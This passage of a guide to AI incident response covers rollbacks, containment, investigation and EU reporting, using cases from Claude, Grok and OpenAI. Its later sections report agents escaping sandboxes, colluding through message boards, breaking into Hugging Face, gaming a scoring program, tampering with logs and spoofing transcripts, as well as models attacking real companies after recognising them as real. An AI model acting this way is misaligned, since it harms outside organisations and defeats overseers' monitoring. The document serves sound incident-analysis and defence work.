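The third bug was harder to find. Claude runs on many chips at once, and before it picks each piece of text, the chips have to share data to find the most probable candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the top choice sometimes disappeared because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second fault. The fast, approximate method for finding the most probable pieces sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools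 were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. The first bug had been live for 30 days when the fix began. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. They also produced noisy results.
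- Its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't see the answers that people were complaining about.
- The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports pointed to no single cause.
- Staff had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

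The last problem is the easiest to fix. Software can mark every change on the control charts, including routine ones, so that whoever investigates a jump can see what changed just before it.

Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It promised to test quality continuously on live systems and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It later required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, although the stated purpose was to study attacks, not to find bugs.

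Anthropic also reverted the models one at a time. According to a notice that Willison quotes, it first announced that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours and that it had restored the earlier serving software, and then found the same fault in Opus 4. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, added Opus 3 to the models affected by another of the faults. When an operator finds a fault in shared software, it should check every product that uses the software that same day.

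The early notices also made the problem sound smaller than it was. One quoted by Willison (2025) says the routing bug affected "a small percentage" of requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. The postmortem discloses much more, but it doesn't give the share of requests affected by the other two bugs.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published a similar account, about changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

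| Change | Live | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things |
| Prompt line that limited final replies to 100 words | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, with a 3 per cent drop on one test |

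Anthropic chose the lower reasoning setting because tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it wrongly thought users would accept the exchange. The deletion bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them only on internal systems, made it hard to reproduce. The word limit had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage by ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and running a broader set of tests.

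As in 2025, each change reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that Anthropic had denied the problem for weeks.

The new controls resemble release gates. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable get a waiting period and a gradual rollout, and more staff use the exact public version. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic had already promised more sensitive tests in its 2025 postmortem, and in 2026 the tests again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. In both years, users' specific examples were important to the diagnosis.

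### What a delay costs

The number of conversations that a fault affects depends on the traffic, the share affected and the time until someone stops it. The example service handles about 41,700 conversations an hour. If a fault affects 0.5 per cent of them, it reaches about 208 an hour:

- in 16 hours, 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 16/24 ≈ 3,300 conversations;
- in two hours, 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 2/24 ≈ 420 conversations.

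The time a fault lasts includes detecting it, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose staff need 14 hours to notice the fault and two to reverse it. Halving the time to reverse it would spare about 210 conversations, while halving the time to notice it would spare about 1,460. Companies that practise only the rollback may be improving the shorter part of the response.

### Choosing how much to switch off

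The retailer has six main ways to contain a fault, listed here from narrowest to widest. The times are targets that it should test in drills.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Cost | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | One minute | Staff issue refunds by hand | Engineer on duty |
| Tighten a filter | Minutes, if the filter exists | More harmless requests blocked | Engineer on duty |
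| Revert the prompt | Minutes | Loss of useful lines added since | Engineer on duty |
| Revert the model | Minutes if the old version is still running, otherwise a day or more | Loss of later improvements, including security ones | Engineer on duty |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to an hour | Every program that shares them stops | Security lead |
| Suspend the product | Minutes | No customer gets an answer from the assistant | Senior manager, or the engineer on duty if no manager replies within 15 minutes |

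The best choice is usually the narrowest measure that will certainly stop the harm. If the assistant is splitting refunds, disabling the refund tool stops it at once, whatever the cause, and customers can still ask about opening hours. Reverting the prompt stops it only if the prompt caused it. Revoking credentials is the right response when the retailer no longer trusts its own software, because the payment system will reject the assistant's requests even if someone has tampered with the refund tool.

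Suspending the whole product for two hours turns away about 83,000 customers to protect about 420. That is worthwhile only if one faulty conversation does more than 200 times as much harm as leaving one customer unanswered (1/0.005 = 200). Giving a customer the wrong return deadline is not that harmful, but sending a home address to a stranger probably is. When staff can't tell which kind of fault they have, they should start with a broad measure and narrow it as they learn more.

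A rollback is itself a change and can fail. The old prompt may refer to a tool that engineers have since renamed, or the supplier may have retired the old model. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. The retailer should therefore keep the last good combination of model, prompt, filters and code together, and practise restoring it.

### Grok and the changes that escaped review

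Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the change bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company did not name the person or explain how the change got through. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another episode in February.

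xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to code that runs before the chatbot added a set of old instructions to what the model received. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Given an extremist post, Grok wrote more of the same. xAI found the responsible lines by ablation and deleted the old code.

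The faulty update was live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the chatbot until about 3 pm, at least three hours later. Because the bot posts in public, it would have been better to disable replies before looking for the cause.

Publishing the prompts did not help either. Willison found that the text xAI blamed was not in the published history, and he suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. With two similar changes within days, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

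Reviewing edits to a prompt file is therefore not enough, because code can alter the text afterwards. The retailer's serving software can hash the complete standing instructions just before they reach the model and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. If the two differ, the software uses the last approved text and alerts the engineer on duty. This check would have caught the May and July changes within seconds, unless the person responsible could also alter the list of approved hashes.

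### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Mythos 5 was a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted security partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

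The order applied immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison's script lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that this was a narrow weakness that did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In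 its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and even the much smaller Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its model, but other researchers could check these results because most of the models it named were publicly available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. After the suspension began on 12 June, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This tighter filter replaced the suspension, but it also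 blocks harmless coding requests more often.

An operator can suspend a product selectively only if it already knows which users it has to exclude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that developers and their customers need to consider controls on users' nationality. A retailer would have to collect sensitive data about every user in case of a rare event, which is hard to justify under data minimisation. The backup model that the retailer keeps in case of a sudden retirement would prepare it better, if its software switches over when the first model stops responding. Neither version pinning nor a contract with 90 days' notice would have helped in this suspension.

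### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback affects only what the product does next. The retailer can still cancel refunds in the one-hour hold, but to recover those the bank has already paid, it would have to write to customers who did nothing wrong. It therefore needs to list, from the traces, every action the assistant took while the fault was active and decide what to do about each one.

Reversing a change also doesn't retract information that the product has already published or disclosed. Information Age reports that some of Grok's antisemitic posts were deleted while it was still writing others. Grok had also insulted Turkey's president, and eWeek reports that the authorities there opened a criminal investigation and a court restricted access to the chatbot's content. The posts also affected a later version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral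 meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and gave undesirable answers, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI had to change the prompt again.

Stored memories can bring a fault back. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on each customer, and during the fault it wrote "refunds above $100: issue in parts". The restored version will read that note and may follow it. Long conversations carry the same risk, because the model rereads its earlier replies at each turn. Every note should therefore include its session number and the prompt version in use, so staff can set aside all notes from the affected period before restarting the assistant.

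An operator only partly controls software that runs on users' own machines. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, but anyone running an older version presumably still had the bug until they updated.

A harmful change is hardest to reverse once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish weights so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in under five hours because customers reached it only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. If it had published the weights, the same order could have stopped new downloads from official sites but not the use of existing copies. A developer that publishes weights can ask people to switch to a corrected version but can't make them, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old copy.

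## Investigating an incident and restarting the system

Restoring an earlier version stops a fault but doesn't show what caused it. After rolling back marketing's prompt line, the retailer still has to find out how many refunds the assistant split, whether the line was the cause, and whether the refund tool is safe to switch on again. Staff assign the incident a severity, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened, look for other affected sessions and establish the causes. Then they repair the faults, test the repair and decide whether to restart. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had to return to steps they had treated as finished.

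### The October 2026 practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that cover this work from preparation to public reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Most of the practices also suit released products. The middle column follows the summary in National Law Review.

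| Practice | What the agencies recommend | At the example service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Minimum permissions, a short list of allowed network destinations, a fast way to stop agents | Applies in full |
| 2. Readiness | Severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports, a risk assessment before any start or restart | Applies; one assessment can cover several similar updates |
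| 3. Monitoring | Checks on the model, the software around it, the machine and the network; decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits | Applies, but leaves out the accounts the assistant uses |
| 4. Secure monitors | Staged attacks on the monitors; no agent access to monitors or logs | Applies in full |
| 5. Evidence | Model weights, saved training versions, environments, logs, refused actions | The retailer keeps its own parts; the supplier has to keep the model |
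| 6. Shutdown | Automatic stops for affected sessions, a pause for similar agents, revoked credentials | Applies, though customers lose a service |
| 7. Recovery | Clean rebuilds, tests of every control before restart, a record of the remaining risk | Applies; precautions in training fall mostly to the supplier |
| 8. Affected parties | Notice, timelines and transcripts for those whose systems the agent used or damaged | Applies |
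| 9. Government | Reports the law requires, then voluntary ones | Legal duties apply; the voluntary reports mainly concern advanced agents |
| 10. The public | Details of the incident, where appropriate | Applies to serious cases |

The gap in the third row matters more for a deployer than for a laboratory. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar points out that the monitoring layers omit the accounts, access grants and tokens through which a released agent acts. The payment system has a record of what the assistant's account did, and the assistant cannot write or edit that evidence.

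OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's own procedure. Reports of a possible incident may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies, set its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams contain it and establish its root cause, scope and impact. They then make longer-term repairs and check whether the law requires a report. The steps come in nearly the same order as the agencies', but the framework gives no severity scale, makes a retrospective optional and sets no conditions for a restart. OpenAI's internal response plan, which the framework only outlines, may cover these points.

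The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry guide, covers types of incident, a response plan, key roles and playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for particular incidents. A company like the retailer probably needs the roles and playbooks first, since an engineer can't learn from a list of good practices whom to call during an incident at night.

### Assigning severity

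The severity level determines whom staff call and how much they switch off before anyone knows the cause. The retailer could use three levels:

| Level | Test | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm has reached outsiders, or may be about to | Strangers receive customers' addresses | Suspend the product, call a senior manager |
| 2 | The assistant got round a limit, whatever the loss | Five $80 refunds after the tool refused $400 | Disable the tool, call the security lead |
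| 3 | The assistant made a mistake within its permissions | Wrong return deadlines | Revert the change, investigate the same day |

Financial loss alone is a poor test of severity. The customer with the broken coffee machine may have been owed the full $400. If so, the split refund cost the retailer nothing, but it still showed that the approval limit did not work. A near-miss also belongs at level 2 if the assistant tried to get round a limit, because the next attempt may succeed.

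As with containment, the level should start high and come down as staff learn more. Anyone should be able to raise it, but only the security lead should lower it, and should record the reason in writing. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking an internal test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and the other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

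| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training runs, agents that could not reach files they needed left notes for one another on an internal server for software packages | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the server | Responders investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
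| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the server fail | Responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
| 5–7 July | | OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Agents built a new message board, got past network controls through another flaw and found exposed passwords | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack |
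| 19–21 July | | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, traced the attack to its own agents, began containment and disclosed it |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

By 27 June the responders knew that the activity came from an ExploitGym run and that agents were using the server as a message board. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, which probably made this alarm easier to dismiss. OpenAI admits in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired a compromised server, but the agents still tended to cooperate through any channel they could write to.

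*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI noticed the July activity six days after the attack ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was the source when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

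OpenAI may be right that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behaviour, but the conditions that led to it can also arise outside laboratories. Agents in released products can share a password, receive tasks they cannot complete and set off alarms that staff have learned to expect.

### Preserving evidence and reconstructing the actions

Staff should first stop the harm without destroying evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage and revoked the agents' credentials. At the retailer, a rollback can overwrite the faulty prompt, the classifier settings and the assistant's notes on customers. The engineer on duty can disable the refund tool, copy all of these and only then roll back. The supplier has to keep the exact model version, or nobody can rerun the session later.

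Investigators may need evidence from months earlier, because an incident can go undetected for that long. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the incident went undetected for 72 days.

Investigators then build a timeline, preferably from records that the agent could not alter. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much this matters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control.

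About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026). Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and often tried to cover their tracks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

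noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, gives the motive as understanding how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's account emphasises the search for material and solutions relevant to the tasks. The difference affects the repair. If the agents wanted answers, better-hidden answers would help, but if they wanted to deceive the scoring program, OpenAI also has to secure that program and stop rewarding models that fool it.

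The same blog reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If so, an investigator who read only transcripts could have reconstructed events that never happened. Network logs and the receiving system's own records are harder for an agent to falsify.

### Finding other affected sessions

After one confirmed case, the operator has to find out how many more there are. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts that day and then stopped all such tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

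In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, the machines were in fact online. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from the same source. The four were:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
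- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour it was available. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it found evidence that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, it had put its intended target out of action and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from leaving. It gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

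The July review missed the January incident because it didn't include the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose quickly. The search left out a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling material for METR.

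The figure of 141,006 was only the number that the search had found, although it sounded like a complete count. A complete inventory has to come from another source. Anthropic could have compared the transcripts with billing or scheduling records of every test that ran, just as the retailer checks its traces against its payment records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

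This is better evidence than the first review, but weaker than the large numbers make it seem. A search with only a 47 per cent chance of catching each incident would still find all four known ones about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four also came from one test builder, and staff knew about them when they designed the search. A stricter check would be to plant test cases of many kinds among the transcripts. If the search found every one of 59 independent cases, Anthropic could be 95 per cent confident that the search catches at least 95 per cent of such cases (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

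Using Claude to review Claude's behaviour adds another risk, because the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model under review. The October practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators also use models from another family.

### Establishing the causes

On 30 July Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed. They had read that they were offline, so they arguably had good reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

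The same post contained evidence against this. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) kept the operational failure as a cause and added two failures in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the meantime, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured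 connection could not explain that case.

Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete because the open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one after recognising it as real. Investigators should examine separately what made the action possible and why the agent took it.

The second question is harder because the model's own later account is unreliable. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.6 afterwards, it consistently answered that it had believed its actions were authorised. But a model questioned later has no memory of the session beyond the transcript it receives, so investigators have to check its answer like any other output. The model's reasoning during the session is better evidence, and SecurityWeek reports that 87 per cent of it treated the attacked systems as part of the exercise. Even this evidence is limited, because Anthropic's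 own research, cited by The Record, found that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes".

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic is rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment and inspecting their internal activity. The retailer can do a simpler version with the coffee-machine session and a dummy refund tool. Suppose it runs the session 50 times with marketing's line and 50 times without it, and the assistant splits the refund in 12 of the runs with the line and one of the runs without it. If the line made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about two of every 1,000 comparisons. The line is therefore very probably a cause, but deleting it would not fully fix the problem, because the assistant also split the refund once without it.

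### Repairing the fault without training it in

The best repairs work whatever the model does. If the refund tool totals all refunds on an order before applying the $100 limit, no prompt wording can get around the limit. The assistant also needs an acceptable option when it can't complete a task, such as a tool that passes the customer to staff. The OpenAI agents' first notes in May came from tasks they could not complete, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that every task is solvable.

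Incidents during training need more care. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so if an agent scores well by cheating and the developer leaves that session in the training data, the model learns to cheat. Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches can also backfire, because training may then favour cheating that the monitor misses. The alternative, which the October practices call "training-safe recovery", is to repair the incident without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

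In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. It resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the tasks that had taught the behaviour. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adapted the version used in training so that models would have no incentive to evade it. According to OpenAI's report, the agents that devised the second message board had trained during the weeks when the first one was available. This is a good reason to examine the model as well as the server, although it doesn't prove that training taught the agents to build the second board.

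Anthropic tested the danger by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment concentrated flaws that would normally be scattered among sound tasks, it shows that such training can cause this behaviour but does not measure how often it does.

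The retailer doesn't train its supplier's model, but it can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it uses highly rated conversations as examples in its prompt or for further training. The coffee-machine customer probably gave the assistant a good rating, so a retailer that reuses conversations this way has to exclude the sessions affected by the fault.

### Testing the repair

The October practices suggest replaying the incident to verify that the stronger controls would have caught it. Staff can send the recorded tool calls to the new controls to check whether the refund tool now refuses the second $80 refund. This test is quick and gives the same result every time. Staff can also rerun the model from just before the fault to check whether it finds another way to issue the second refund. If the fault originally appeared in one run out of 100, staff need about 300 runs without it to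 be 95 per cent confident that its rate has fallen (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Replaying an incident tests only the route that the agent took last time. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared password from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted what agents could request from it. These controls would probably have stopped the June incident, but by 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages, and by 9 July they had found another flaw that let them out.

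Testers therefore also need to attack the repaired system without a script. Before each evaluation, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. The agencies recommend using AI for such attacks only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. At the retailer, staff and a second model could spend a day trying to make the dummy refund tool issue more than $100 without approval.

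### Deciding on a restart

OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it had discovered that agents controlled an internal server. Under the October practices, senior leaders would first have to be satisfied with the risk, and staff would have to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all worked. For the refund tool, the retailer could require the following:

- Staff have compared the list of affected sessions with the payment records.
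- The investigation explains both how the assistant could split refunds and why it did.
- The new limit has passed the replay and the unscripted attack.
- Someone has triggered the alarm and the off switch on purpose, and both worked.
- A senior manager who doesn't depend on the launch date has signed a note of the remaining risk.

A restart can also be gradual. Anthropic resumed its internal hacking tests after deploying a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners resumed under new rules. One rule was that prompts should give instructions, such as not to access the internet, instead of making claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. Most reinforcement learning resumed, but some high-risk tasks stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. The retailer could likewise restore refunds of up to $20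 first.

Managers should agree on the restart conditions beforehand, as with the stop conditions for a canary release, because the risk of a second incident is harder to measure than the losses from waiting.

### Internal and independent investigation

A company's own staff know where the logs are and can start investigating within hours. Anthropic found three incidents in two days, which no outsider could have done. But the staff may be investigating their own decisions, and their employer benefits if the explanation is a misconfigured machine rather than a defect in its main product.

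Outsiders can correct for this only if they are allowed to examine the company's embarrassing decisions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators had access to only some of the company's data. The web version of their report, by Wijk and colleagues, gives 26 June as the start of the period, although they concentrated on the July week. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

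That week begins on the day OpenAI resumed its tests. The outsiders could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why people let the June run continue and why they restarted the tests so soon. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access as the US board that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse.

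METR has since proposed a wider scope, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would find out which safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people or colluded. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry publish the basic facts sooner.

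Anthropic agreed to broader terms in September. METR has an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The arrangement was useful before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic found the batch that its own search had missed when it prepared the transcripts for METR.

An internal investigation is enough for most incidents at the retailer, provided that someone outside the responsible team leads it. For a level 1 incident, the retailer should hire an outside firm on terms agreed in advance. The investigators should choose the dates, read the original logs, interview whoever approved the restart and report directly to the board. The supply contract's audit rights should extend to these investigators.

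## Reporting incidents to authorities in the European Union

Several European Union laws can require an operator to report an AI incident, so the operator first has to determine which of them cover its product and the harm. Under the AI Act, the duty to report depends on the kind of system or model involved. Data protection law applies if personal data is exposed, lost or altered, and cybersecurity laws apply to certain sectors and products.

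Suppose the retailer's assistant tells a customer that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, and the customer dies. A death meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the retailer does not have to report it under Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems. The model supplier may have to report it under Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

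### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of the harms the article lists. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets each part of this definition for high-risk systems.

The first part, "an incident or malfunctioning", is easy to meet. The draft includes misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation.

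The second part of the definition is causation, which may be indirect. A failure counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the failure has caused the harm, even though a person made the final decision. The draft excludes harm that results from users' own unexpected errors. The definition also excludes near-misses, because it requires actual harm.

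The list of harms does most of the filtering. The deadlines in the table are those of Article 73.

| Harm | The Commission's draft reading | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No further test | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | For example, a life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital or a serious psychological illness | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, lost records that nobody can restore, or a substation that takes years to replace | 2 days |
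| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property | The owner can no longer use it as intended; the loss should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price | 15 days |
| Serious harm to the environment | For example, contamination or disrupted ecosystems | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms a group's interests in several member states. This matters for software because the same fault often appears at once everywhere the software is used. If the retailer's own recruitment tool rejected applicants of one ethnicity in its German, French and Spanish branches, the retailer might have two days to report the incident instead of 15.

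The Commission's draft requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights that are both serious and large, but the Act sets neither condition. The Commission added them to keep authorities from receiving reports they could not act on. That aim is sensible, but a court could reject the conditions and apply the Act as written. A provider that finds a clear case of discrimination against a few dozen people would therefore be safer reporting it.

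### Article 73: high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where it occurred, it reports in the country where the deployer has its place of business. The provider has to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The periods in the table are maximums, and they start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If the facts are incomplete, the provider sends an initial report and adds to it later.

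A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A company that licenses a recruitment tool therefore needs the provider's emergency contact and should know how to file the report itself.

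Article 73 does not list what the report must contain, but the Commission published a draft form with its guidance. The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

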